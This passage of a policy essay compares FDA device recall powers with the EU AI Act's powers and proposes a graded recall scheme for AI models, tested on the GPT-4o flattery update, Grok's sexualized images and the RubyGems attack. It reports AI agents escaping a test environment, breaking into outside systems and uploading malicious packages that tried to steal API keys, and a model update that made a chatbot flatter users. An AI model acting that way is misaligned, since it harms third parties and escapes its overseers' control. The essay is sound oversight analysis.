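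Some cases should close because the danger turns out to be small. In July 2026, NHTSA closed an investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing the low hazard it had found, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). That is a sensible reason to close a case, but this one had been open since 2022. A chatbot could go through twenty major updates in four years, so a regulator of AI models would need to set dates for reviewing whether each open case's grade is still right.

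After a case closes, the company should keep its tests and run them before every major release. Most of the work is in writing the scenarios, which is already done. If a later version fails, the regulator could reopen the case with the old evidence and grade, and the company couldn't plausibly argue that it had no reason to look for the problem.

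## Who can order a correction

A regulator can agree on tests and closing dates with a cooperative company, but it needs legal power to make an unwilling one change its product. The FDA has had that power over medical devices since 1990 and has used it four times. The European Commission gained a comparable power over general-purpose AI models in August 2026. In the United States, no agency can order the recall of a companion chatbot.

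### How the FDA orders a recall

The FDA's *21 CFR Part 810*, the federal regulation on mandatory device recalls, sets out four steps:

1. The FDA gives the company a chance to consult. It must then find a reasonable probability that the device would cause death or serious harm to health, which means that the harm is more likely than not. Temporary, reversible injuries that don't threaten life aren't enough.
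2. The agency issues a stop order. The company must immediately stop distributing the device, notify health professionals and hospitals, and tell them to stop using it. The FDA has to state its grounds, and it can demand sales figures and the names of customers.
3. The company can request a hearing, usually within a few working days. The hearing normally takes place within 10 working days of the stop order. The company can object in writing instead.
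4. Within 15 working days of the hearing, the FDA confirms, changes or cancels the stop order, or expands it into a recall order. If the company doesn't contest the stop order, the recall order follows automatically.

An ordered recall gives the FDA much more control than a voluntary one. The agency can set a timetable and rewrite the company's recall strategy, and the company must follow the FDA's version. The company must also check the recall's effectiveness with everyone who should have received a notice. The FDA can't make a company take devices back from individual patients, but the company must arrange for those patients to be told about the risk.

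The deadlines allow up to 25 working days, or five weeks, between the stop order and the recall order. A chatbot flaw that causes 1.8 serious harms a week, as in the middle scenario for ChatGPT, would cause nine in that time. However, the stop order takes effect before the hearing, so the company can't keep selling the product while it contests the order. That sequence would suit AI models well, but the content of the order would need to change, since shutting down a general-purpose chatbot over its insulin advice would be excessive if a filter could block that advice the same day.

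The first step, the FDA's finding, is the weak point because the regulation sets no deadline for it and the threshold is high. The threshold uses the wording of the Class I definition, so the power doesn't extend to less serious recalls. Of the 3,934 recalls GAO examined in its December 2025 audit, only 350 (9%) were Class I, while 88% were Class II.

### Nearly 4,000 recalls without an order

All of those recalls, from fiscal years 2020 to 2024, were voluntary. According to GAO, the manufacturer identified the problem itself in 3,788 of them (96%). In another 145, the FDA identified a violation and the company agreed to act. In the remaining case, the FDA formally requested a recall, which still counts as voluntary because the company can refuse.

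The FDA has ordered four recalls, which involved a wheelchair lift, a ventilating system, a feeding pump and a disinfecting solution. The most recent was in 1992.

Informal pressure can get a company to act quickly. In 2022 the FDA wrote to health care providers about reports that a silicone breathing tube could block a patient's airway. Two days later, the manufacturer sent its customers a safety notice. But the problem continued, and in July 2024, after 77 complaints, some involving deaths, the manufacturer told customers to remove the tubes and stop using them.

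Pressuring a company can also take months. An FDA inspector discovered in 2023 that a warming blanket for hypothermia patients had burned people's skin, and that the manufacturer hadn't reported the burns as the law requires. The FDA sent a warning letter in March 2024, and the manufacturer began a recall nine months later. In the case that led to a formal request, the request also came nine months after the warning letter.

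In a voluntary recall, the FDA can't force a company to change its notices or any other part of its recall strategy. If the FDA publishes its own warning because a manufacturer won't, doctors and patients may get two different accounts of the danger. In one case, a manufacturer proposed changing a device's instructions, but the FDA thought the device should come off the market. The manufacturer gave in after emails and several conference calls.

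In principle, the FDA could end such arguments by making the recall mandatory, but officials told GAO that this takes too much time and staff. They also hadn't determined whether the agency needed a simpler power to correct a company's strategy, and nobody had asked Congress for one. GAO recommended that the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the FDA, look into this, and the department said it would consider the idea.

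That simpler power seems more useful for AI than another rarely used power to order a full recall. Most disagreements between a regulator and an AI provider would probably be about details, such as whether to message users directly or how many tests a fix needs. A regulator that could only advise or order a formal recall would usually advise.

### Too few people to check

FDA officials also told GAO that they often lack the staff to read companies' status reports, because they concentrate on Class I recalls and on the early stages of each case. Closing recalls is a low priority. The FDA aims to close a recall within three months of the manufacturer finishing its work, but it missed that target 74% of the time, up from 51% in GAO's 2011 audit. The average wait for Class I recalls was 263 working days, or about a year.

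Closing a case late can hurt patients, because they may avoid a device that the company has already repaired. Similarly, an open case about an AI model could drive users to a competitor's model with a worse but unreported flaw.

The FDA tried to hire three more people for recalls and a fourth on contract. A federal hiring freeze in early 2025 left the three posts empty, and the contract fell through. Officials warned GAO that without more staff they might not be able to use any new powers either.

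An AI regulator would oversee fewer products than the FDA, which is responsible for more than 190,000 kinds of device. But each major AI model changes several times a year, and testing one fix properly can take hundreds of thousands of conversations. If a legislature created a recall power without funding staff to investigate and run tests, the regulator would rely on companies to do most of that work, much as the FDA does.

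### The Philips breathing machines

The 2021 recall of Philips Respironics breathing machines shows what can go wrong when a regulator relies on the manufacturer. The foam in the machines broke down and could release toxic material into patients' lungs.

The FDA had received hundreds of complaints over many years and never ordered a recall, according to an investigation by ProPublica and the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette*. Philips had received thousands more without telling the agency. Some patients learned of the recall months or years after it began, and kept using their machines in the meantime.

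The FDA says it acted as soon as it learned of safety concerns. That is hard to reconcile with the hundreds of complaints, although they may have been easy to overlook. FDA officials told GAO that they review two to four million adverse event reports a year. The thousands of complaints that Philips withheld would have made the pattern much easier to see.

Since 2021, the FDA has received more than 500 reports of deaths associated with the machines. These reports don't prove that the foam killed anyone, since people who need help breathing are often already ill. Philips says the foam caused "no appreciable harm". It agreed to pay more than $1 billion to settle patients' lawsuits, without admitting fault, and promised the Justice Department that it would hire an independent safety monitor and accept regular inspections.

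To issue an order earlier, the FDA would have needed evidence that serious harm was more likely than not, and much of the evidence was in Philips's files. The standard stop order would then have included an instruction to hospitals and doctors to stop using the machines immediately. An order with fixed contents is poorly suited to ventilators, chatbots whose users depend on them, and other products that people can't safely stop using suddenly.

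In this case, reporting failed before enforcement did. A regulator can't make much use of a recall power if it doesn't know about the danger, so an AI scheme would need penalties for hiding complaints as well as for refusing to act on them. In December 2025, two members of Congress introduced a bill in response to GAO's findings. Part of it would create an electronic format for recall alerts, which some companies still send by fax. That should help patients hear about a recall sooner, but it wouldn't by itself make a manufacturer disclose its complaints.

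### The European Commission's powers over AI models

Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models, and national authorities enforce them for most other AI systems (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

Cornelißen summarizes the four articles of the Act that give the Commission its powers over general-purpose models. Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information, and under Article 92 it can test a model or have outside experts test it. Article 93 lets it order corrective action, which can mean requiring a provider to meet its legal duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. Under Article 101 it can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

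The Commission can also fine a company for giving false or incomplete answers or for refusing access to its model. If Philips had been an AI provider under these rules, the Commission could have fined it for hiding complaints, but only if the Commission had known to ask about them.

Before it uses Article 93, the Commission can hold a "structured dialogue" in which the provider offers commitments, and it can then make those commitments binding. This solves a problem the FDA has, because the company keeps some choice over the correction but can't quietly abandon it later.

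The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, adds the procedural details. Testers can have as much access as the provider's own employees, including the model's parameters and source code. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging so that it can't watch the tests, which would make it harder to train a model on the regulator's questions.

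The regulation also allows emergency measures before formal proceedings begin. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health, the Commission can keep a model off the market based on preliminary evidence that the provider has broken the Act. In ordinary proceedings that could end in a fine, the provider gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. The Commission can reopen a closed case if the provider breaks its commitments, if the corrective measures don't work, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

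| | FDA | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Medical devices | General-purpose AI models |
| Basis for a recall | Serious harm or death is more likely than not | A recall is necessary and appropriate |
| Emergency step | Stop order before the hearing | Interim measures before formal proceedings |
| Company's chance to respond | Hearing, normally within 10 working days of the stop order | At least 21 days to answer preliminary findings |
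| Use so far | Four recall orders, the last in 1992 | No known recall by early December 2026 |

On paper, the Commission's powers are broader and more flexible than the FDA's, but they are less certain to apply to ordinary behavioral harm. The extra duties for the most capable models cover systemic risks, and a chatbot that puts a few people with diabetes in hospital may not pose one. Providers of high-risk systems will have to correct faults without waiting for an order, but those duties have been postponed and may not cover a general-purpose chatbot.

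Since December 2, 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexually explicit content showing people without their consent. An authority enforcing the ban doesn't have to decide first how serious the harm is.

Staffing could be as much of a problem as it is at the FDA. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people shortly before the powers took effect, as Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

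### The first test of those powers

The Commission started by requesting information. In late August 2026, it wrote to more than 30 providers, mainly companies that weren't already in informal contact with the AI Office. On September 11, the day researchers published their report on RubyGems, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told journalists that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen notes that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

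In October, Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over two incidents from the summer. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed in a speech that the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, but didn't name the companies.

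*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disputed whether the Act applied. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. The exemption makes sense for an experiment that stays inside a laboratory, but much less sense for one that breaks into someone else's computers.

The Commission may have a way around the exemption. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The violation would then be the company's poor preparation, and the break-in would be evidence of it. It is uncertain whether courts would accept this theory.

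Bloomberg reported on December 4 that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. By then, the Commission had held its enforcement powers for four months. That is longer than the roughly ten weeks between major updates to GPT-4o, though it isn't slow for a first case under a new law. If the Commission takes this long over a dangerous chatbot already in use, it will need to rely on its emergency measures.

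A recall would also be an odd remedy for these two incidents, because if the model involved was never released, there is nothing to withdraw from the market. The useful corrections would be better isolation of test environments and closer monitoring of agents. The closest equivalent for devices is a stock recovery, but unlike a faulty pump in a warehouse, an unreleased model can harm people outside the company.

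### Bernstein's proposal for companion chatbots

The United States has nothing like Article 93. The leading AI companies' commitments to the White House are voluntary. State attorneys general can sue, as eight did in October 2026, but a judge then has to decide, often after years of litigation.

*From Bans to Recalls* (Bernstein, 2026), a policy brief for the Brookings Institution, proposes a power to recall AI companions, meaning chatbots that simulate a human relationship. The term covers both specialized apps and features of general products such as ChatGPT. Bernstein argues that these chatbots can encourage self-harm, make people emotionally dependent and stop children from developing social skills.

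In her plan, companies would eventually have to prove that a new companion chatbot is safe before releasing it. Since many chatbots are already in use, she considers recall the most urgent tool. The FDA, the Federal Trade Commission or a new agency could have the power to order recalls. Companies would also have to report harm and changes in how people use their products, and schools or other organizations that provide the chatbots might have to report too.

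A company could carry out a recall through a remote update that changes or disables a harmful feature, as carmakers already do. If the company is based abroad, the government could require Apple and Google to remove the app from their US stores. A recalled chatbot could return once its maker showed it was safe.

Bernstein also argues that proposed bans on companion chatbots for minors amount to recalls, because a company could redesign its product and bring it back. This argument is only partly convincing. A device recall starts with evidence about a particular product, whereas these bans would apply to every chatbot that simulates companionship, including one that had never hurt a child. If simulated companionship is the prohibited feature, a company can't fix the chatbot without turning it into a different product.

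Bernstein is also too confident about free speech. She writes that courts have so far declined to treat companion chatbots' output as protected speech, but in the case she cites, *Garcia*, the judge only declined to decide the question at an early stage. Orders about design features, such as a chatbot's begging users not to leave, would be easier to defend against free speech challenges than bans on topics.

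### Does the power work by existing?

Bernstein's main claim about enforcement is that a recall power works mostly because companies know it exists. They recall dangerous products voluntarily to avoid an order, so the regulator rarely has to issue one. GAO's figures of 3,934 voluntary recalls and no orders fit this claim well.

They would also fit if companies had other reasons to act. A manufacturer that keeps selling a dangerous device risks lawsuits and losing its customers' trust, and the FDA can ask a court to stop it. Drug companies carried out 318 recalls in fiscal year 2024, even though the FDA has traditionally had no general power to order drug recalls. Comparing device recalls before and after 1990, when the FDA gained the power to order them, would test the claim better.

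The Philips case is clear evidence that the mere existence of the power doesn't always make a company act promptly, because the power existed the whole time Philips was collecting complaints. One notorious case can't show how often this happens, and neither can GAO's figures, which record when a recall began but not how long the company had known about the fault.

A simple calculation shows what the threat depends on. Suppose a company cares only about money and a proper fix costs R. If it does nothing, the regulator catches it with probability p, and it must then pay for the fix and an additional penalty L. Fixing the problem early is cheaper if

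R < p × (R + L)

If the fix costs $100 million and the penalty is $400 million, the chance of getting caught has to be above 20% for fixing the problem to be the less expensive choice. With a penalty of $100 million, it has to be above 50%. These numbers are invented, but they show why hidden complaints matter, because a company that can keep its chance of getting caught low by not reporting has little to fear from a severe penalty.

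An AI company that corrects its model may lose users to a more flattering competitor. Bernstein makes this point about companion chatbots in general, and it is the best part of her case for a mandatory rule. If every company has to make the same correction, none loses users to a rival that refuses.

### Replacing one model with another

A provider can escape an order by retiring the model named in it and offering a new one with the same flaw, which a device manufacturer usually can't do. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT with 15 days' notice and already had newer models in place. A manufacturer that withdraws an insulin pump can't normally design another and get it cleared in two weeks.

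This could defeat the threat completely. Suppose the company in the example can replace the named model for $30 million, without fixing the behavior.

| Consequence if the regulator catches the company | Cost to the company | Chance of getting caught that makes an early fix cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| It must fix the behavior and pay $400 million | $500 million | Above 20% |
| It must fix the behavior and pay $100 million | $200 million | Above 50% |
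| It must withdraw only the named model | $30 million | None, even at 100% |

In the last row, the company would rather be caught every time than pay $100 million for a real fix.

Bernstein's proposal handles this better than recalling a single model version would. It targets a type of product, so a companion app for children would remain off the market even if its maker switched to a new model. It also rightly requires the maker to demonstrate safety before the app returns. But the proposal would be too broad for a general-purpose chatbot, because the regulator usually wants to stop one behavior and keep the rest of the service.

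For those chatbots, an order should name the behavior and carry over to the next model, like an open case. The Commission could probably achieve this through binding commitments worded to cover future models. Its power to reopen a case may not be enough by itself, because one ground for reopening is a change in the risks of "the general-purpose AI model concerned", and a provider could argue that its new model is a different one.

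## A graded scheme applied to three incidents

An order that covers a harmful behavior from one model to the next still has to specify what the company must do and by when. The scheme below does that in three grades. It is only an illustration, which no country has adopted and nobody has proposed. It follows the rules for medical devices fairly closely, and three real incidents show where those rules stop working.

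### The scheme

| | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | More than one expected serious harm a month, or a monthly risk above 1 in 10,000 for each exposed person | Serious harm is possible but below both limits, or temporary harm is likely | The model breaks its provider's published rules, but harm is unlikely |
| First action | Restriction or rollback within 24 hours | Any step that lowers the risk, within 10 working days | Fix in the next update |
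| Report to the regulator | Within 2 days, then every 2 weeks | Within 15 days, then every 4 weeks | None, but the provider keeps a record |
| Notice | Direct message to all users who may be affected, and a public warning within 24 hours | Direct message to users who may need to act | Entry in a public log |
| Closure | Outside testing before the restriction ends and again on the next major version, plus a check that every recipient got the notice | The provider's own tests, repeated on the next major version, plus a check of 10% of recipients | The update is in use |

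"Serious harm" means death, an injury that needs hospital treatment, serious damage to property, or a grave violation of someone's rights, such as a sexual image made without consent. Three events go straight to Grade 1 without any estimate of probability, as Gomez and colleagues suggest: help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's parameters, and loss of control over a model.

The deadlines start when the provider has both a credible claim of serious harm and a record of the model producing a relevant output. If nobody has claimed serious harm, they start when an employee confirms the behavior. The provider chooses the restriction, but it has to work in every product where the behavior occurs.

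Most of the numbers come from existing rules:

| Part of the scheme | Rule it follows |
|---|---|
| 24 hours for the first action | California's SB 53, which allows 24 hours to report an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| 10 working days for the first action | US deadline for reporting a device correction or removal |
| Reports within 2 and 15 days | EU device rules and Article 73 of the AI Act |
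| Updates every 2 or 4 weeks | The FDA's usual interval for recall status reports |
| Public warning within 24 hours | FDA guidance on public warnings |
| Checks of all recipients or 10% | Levels A and C of the FDA's effectiveness checks |
| A record without a report | US rule for the mildest device corrections |
| Outside testing | The European Commission's power to have outside experts test a model |
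| One serious harm a month, and 1 in 10,000 | None |

Neither US nor EU device law sets a general deadline for making a correction, so both deadlines for the first action come from reporting rules. A 24-hour deadline is demanding but feasible for a hosted model, since OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took about that long.

The two limits in the first row are invented, but they give sensible results on cases with known or assumed numbers. The t:connect app had roughly one reported injury a month for every 800 copies, which would put it in Grade 1. The low scenario for suicidal ChatGPT users, with about 0.08 serious harms a month, falls into Grade 2, and the middle scenario, with about eight, falls into Grade 1.

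### Provisional grades

The scheme requires a provider to choose a provisional grade within 24 hours of discovering a harmful behavior, when it rarely knows how many people the behavior will hurt. The provider bases the grade on the alleged harm, how many users got a similar output, and whether the model is still producing it. If there is a credible claim of serious harm and the evidence fits two grades, the higher one applies. Without such a claim, the behavior can't start above Grade 2, unless it is one of the three automatic events. Without this limit, a provider would have to restrict a popular chatbot whenever someone suggested a hypothetical way it could cause a death.

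The regulator has two working days, the normal time for an FDA hazard evaluation, to confirm or change the grade. It then reviews the grade at least every two weeks while new evidence is arriving. The provider can raise the grade at any time, but only the regulator can lower it, and only because of new evidence about the behavior. A lack of complaints isn't enough, because the people affected may not know that a model was involved in their injury.

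In the insulin example, an employee finds the dangerous answer on June 8, a week after the complaint. The provider would have to assign Grade 1, block such answers by June 9 and report by June 10. If a search then showed that the model had given the wrong dose only once, after the user made a typing error, the regulator could lower the grade to 2. The provider would have blocked some useful answers for a few days, which seems an acceptable tradeoff.

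### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter users reached every user on April 25, 2025. The deadlines would have started on Sunday, April 27, when the company could see that something was wrong. The update would have started in Grade 2 because OpenAI then had no confirmed injury and, as far as its published accounts show, no credible claim of one.

OpenAI would then have had until May 9 to lower the risk and until May 12 to report. It changed the system prompt that night and completed most of the rollback by April 29. A slower company could have left the update running about ten days longer without missing a deadline.

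The scheme would have added more at the end of the case by requiring OpenAI to measure sycophancy in the restored version and again in the next major version before the case could close.

The main difficulty is assigning the grade. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so the update would have exceeded the Grade 1 limit if it seriously hurt more than one user in 500 million a month. No study could detect a risk that small. Few of the people harmed would complain. Someone who stopped taking medication after a few days of encouragement might well consider it their own decision.

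One repair is to treat a measured change in behavior as a claim of serious harm. EU device law similarly requires manufacturers to report a significant rise in minor incidents. The provider would run the same tests on every new version. If the rate of a listed behavior, such as siding with users who are clearly in the wrong, rose by more than five percentage points, the new version would go into Grade 1 until the provider could explain the increase.

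False alarms would be infrequent. Suppose the provider tests 20 behaviors in each of five updates a year, for a total of 100 comparisons. If it uses 1,000 independent test conversations per version and each behavior appears in half of them, chance alone would produce a rise of more than five percentage points in about 1.3% of comparisons, or slightly more than once a year. With 2,000 conversations per version, this would happen about once in 13 years.

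The larger problem is that a real rise can be harmless. Many users want a warmer chatbot, which may agree with people a little more often. The provider would have to withdraw such an update within a day and argue about it afterwards. The repair also works only for behaviors on the list.

### The Grok images

The Grok case is much easier to grade, and the evidence was public from the start. Grok had an account on X, the social media platform that xAI owned, where users could ask it to alter a photo of a real person and it would post the result publicly. According to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia, reported in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026), image generation and editing became available to all Grok users in December 2025.

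Use of Grok to make images rose sharply on December 31, when Elon Musk, xAI's founder, shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to January 8, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine. They conservatively estimated that 1.8 million were sexualized images of women.

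The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated a higher total of about three million sexualized images over 11 days, based on classifying about 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualized. The sample included 101 sexualized images of children, from which the center estimated a total of more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. The center counted people in underwear or swimwear as sexualized, so its overall total may include pictures that nobody objected to. Even so, Grade 1 requires only one expected serious harm a month.

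#### What xAI restricted

On January 8, X limited Grok's image generation on the platform to paying users. The number of images fell considerably, but Virginia's lawsuit argues that the change "simply made that generation profitable."

On January 14, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid. It also blocked all users on X from generating such images in places where they are illegal, according to *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026). After that, Grok's account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Conger and colleagues found that the restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app and website.

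Nine Reuters reporters tested Grok by uploading clothed photos of themselves and each other, often telling it that the person hadn't agreed or would be humiliated. Their report, carried by the Irish Examiner as *Grok still produces sexualized images*, found that Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 requests in mid-January (82%) and 29 of 43 in late January (67%). The drop could easily be chance, and the reporters didn't try to obtain full nudity. But ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused all of the same or nearly identical requests, so a safer design was clearly available.

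In June, dozens of nonconsensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician were still accessible on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), which relays an investigation by WIRED.

#### What regulators did

The quickest official responses were also the bluntest. Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok on January 10, and Malaysia did the same on January 11. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, a news roundup, reports that three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores, a step that Bernstein's proposal would let the government require in some cases.

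The formal cases have moved much more slowly. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened one on January 12. As of the October update to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), it hadn't issued provisional findings. It had, however, found that some accounts with no proof of age could see pornography on X, and the company fixed this at once. Ofcom then narrowed the investigation to illegal content. It can fine the company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

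Ofcom can also ask a court to block a site before an investigation ends, but that requires almost as much evidence as a final order. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom to a House of Lords committee, suggests a new power to make companies take interim action in urgent cases. A Grade 1 restriction would have much the same effect.

On January 26, the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It had not reached a decision by December 3, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). In France, judges took over a wider investigation of X in May, after Musk failed to appear for questioning (*Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*, Reuters, 2026). Canada's privacy commissioner reached a conclusion sooner, which *Privacy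 commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported on June 11.

In the US, California's attorney general announced an investigation on January 14. Virginia and Oregon sued on November 23. Virginia alleges that the company's January statements about its safeguards were misleading, and wants $2,500 for each willful violation of the state's consumer protection law. xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, says it promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse Grok.

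*EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the new ban requires providers to have adequate safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection, before they offer an image generator in the EU.

#### What Grade 1 would have required

The deadlines would have started on January 5 at the latest, when a woman publicly demanded the deletion of a sexualized image of herself. Both her complaint and the image were on the company's own platform. The company would have had to stop the behavior on X, in the app and on the website by January 6, and report by January 7. The simplest way to stop it would probably have been to switch off the editing of photos of real people until outside testers found that a narrower safeguard worked.

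Instead, the first partial restriction came on January 8. Grok was posting an average of about 200,000 sexualized images of women a day, which at that rate comes to roughly 400,000 over those two days. The scheme would also have barred the company from restoring the feature with a failure rate close to the one Reuters found.

The scheme works less well for the people in the images. It sends direct messages to users, who in this case include the people who asked for the images. The regulator could confirm that every user received the notice without learning anything about the victims, and the case could close while the images remained online. On January 15, 29% of the sexualized images of children in the center's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, and removed images could still be opened through direct links.

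To fix this, the scheme could give people depicted in an image the same standing as users and let them file claims without an account. The provider would have to delete the image and any identical copies it hosts, and the case would stay open until the provider had dealt with the claims. Software can find identical copies by comparing files, so the provider wouldn't have to search for anyone's face.

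The main demand on the company would be staff time. If one in 100 of the 1.8 million images led to a claim and each claim took ten minutes, the work would take 3,000 hours. Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents cited by Vergnolle, and a team of three would need about six months. Some claims would be false, such as one from a politician who wants a legitimate cartoon removed. The company would have to check each claimant's identity, which means asking victims for proof at a very bad moment. It could reduce the burden on victims by hiding an image first and checking afterwards, at the risk of temporarily hiding some lawful images.

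### The RubyGems incident

A scheme for released products may not apply to the RubyGems case, because the OpenAI agents involved were apparently still in training.

In May, the registry's staff knew they were under attack but didn't know who was responsible. Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff* described hundreds of malicious packages, with code that tried to steal data from the registry's developers. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) later reconstructed the timeline from the public packages. The first package appeared on May 5, and the agents submitted more than 2,000 on May 11 and 12. After the registry reopened to new users on May 16, agents uploaded five more in late May and 83 on June 18.

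Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, but anyone could have added that. Better evidence of OpenAI's role is that the agents fetched material similar to what the agents in the wiki incident fetched, and in similar ways. OpenAI had confirmed that the wiki agents were its own. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, finds this similarity the most convincing point. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack*, reports that OpenAI was still investigating on September 15. The company has since acknowledged that its agents used the registry, but not that they tried to exploit security flaws.

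If the scheme covered the agents, a provisional Grade 1 would fit. Kitts and colleagues report that the agents tried to steal users' API keys, the credentials that let software act on someone's account. A thief with a key might be able to publish altered software under a trusted name. Agents attacking an outside registry on their own initiative would also count as a loss of control. The researchers don't know whether the attempt succeeded. If the regulator found from OpenAI's logs that the agents obtained no keys and had no access to anything else important, it could lower the grade to 2, because the known damage was four days without new sign-ups and a lot of work for the registry's staff.

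As written, though, the scheme would have required nothing, because it applies only to models already in public use. The RubyGems registry wouldn't have received a notice under the scheme either, because it wasn't OpenAI's customer.

The obvious fix is to apply the scheme as soon as a model can reach computers outside the company. The company would have to keep logs of what its agents do there, search them for signs of an attack, and notify the owners of any affected system. If OpenAI had noticed the uploads on May 12, it would have had to restrict the agents by May 13 and report by May 14.

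That would have prevented only the 88 later uploads that Kitts and colleagues list. The notice to RubyGems would have helped more, because the flaw that the agents tried to exploit stayed open for over two months, until the registry's developers found it independently and fixed it. With OpenAI's logs, they could have started work on it in May.

No member of the public depends on an unreleased model, so restricting it affects mainly the company, which has to accept slower research and the cost of monitoring. As an invented example, suppose the company runs a million agent tasks a week with internet access, an alarm flags one in 10,000, and each flagged task takes half an hour to review. That is 50 hours of work a week, little more than one full-time job. An alarm that flagged one task in 100 would require 5,000 hours, so the cost of monitoring depends mostly on how accurate it is. In any case,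 2,000 uploads to one site in two days should be easy to notice.

### How providers could game the scheme

Each of these repairs gives providers something new to dispute. A company that wants a lower grade can argue for one in several ways, most of which don't require lying.

A provider could split one problem into several. Suppose a flaw causes four serious harms a month, and the provider files it as five behaviors, one for each language. If the harms are evenly spread, each behavior causes 0.8 a month, and all five fall into Grade 2. The Grok images are an extreme case, since Gomez and colleagues rated a single image far lower than the whole episode. The regulator therefore needs the power to combine cases that involve the same kind of harm, across versions and products. But combining cases too broadly would put every complaint about bad medical advice into one permanent Grade 1 case.

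The limit on changes between versions can miss gradual increases. If sycophancy rises by four points in each of five updates, it ends up 20 points higher without triggering the five-point limit. A company could do this deliberately, or by accident if it follows users' ratings. Also comparing each version with a fixed older one would catch the drift, although the comparison becomes less meaningful as people start using the model for new things.

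Providers would also supply many of the numbers that determine the grade. For suicidal ChatGPT users, assumptions that looked defensible produced estimates from about one serious harm a year to 8,400. A company could choose the low end and call it a best estimate. The regulator could set default values for probabilities that nobody has measured and let companies replace them with values supported by evidence. High defaults would give companies a reason to collect that evidence, but until then would put some harmless behaviors in too high a grade.

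A provider may blame its users, as Grok's developer did. Some users did commit crimes, but that doesn't lower the grade, just as user error doesn't excuse a device manufacturer from reporting a correction. Virginia alleges that Grok's instructions were to "assume good intent" and not to treat words like "girl" as necessarily implying a minor. If so, the company could have changed part of the behavior by editing those instructions.

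The hardest tactic to stop is a company's choice not to look for harm. The Digital Services Act already requires X to assess the risks of its service every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item." X may have believed that Grok was outside the scope of the reports, but either way Grok's risks were left out. In the RubyGems case, Willison points out that OpenAI either hadn't found the attack in its own logs or had found it and not told the registry. The scheme as written would treat OpenAI much more leniently if it hadn't found the attack, because no deadline starts until the company knows.

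One countermeasure is to start a case one grade higher if outsiders discover the harm first and the provider's own records already contained the evidence. The RubyGems incident would have qualified if OpenAI's logs recorded the uploads. This rule gives providers a reason to search their records but also a reason to delete them, so the scheme would have to require them to keep logs for a minimum period. For a public chatbot, that means storing private conversations that users might prefer to have deleted.
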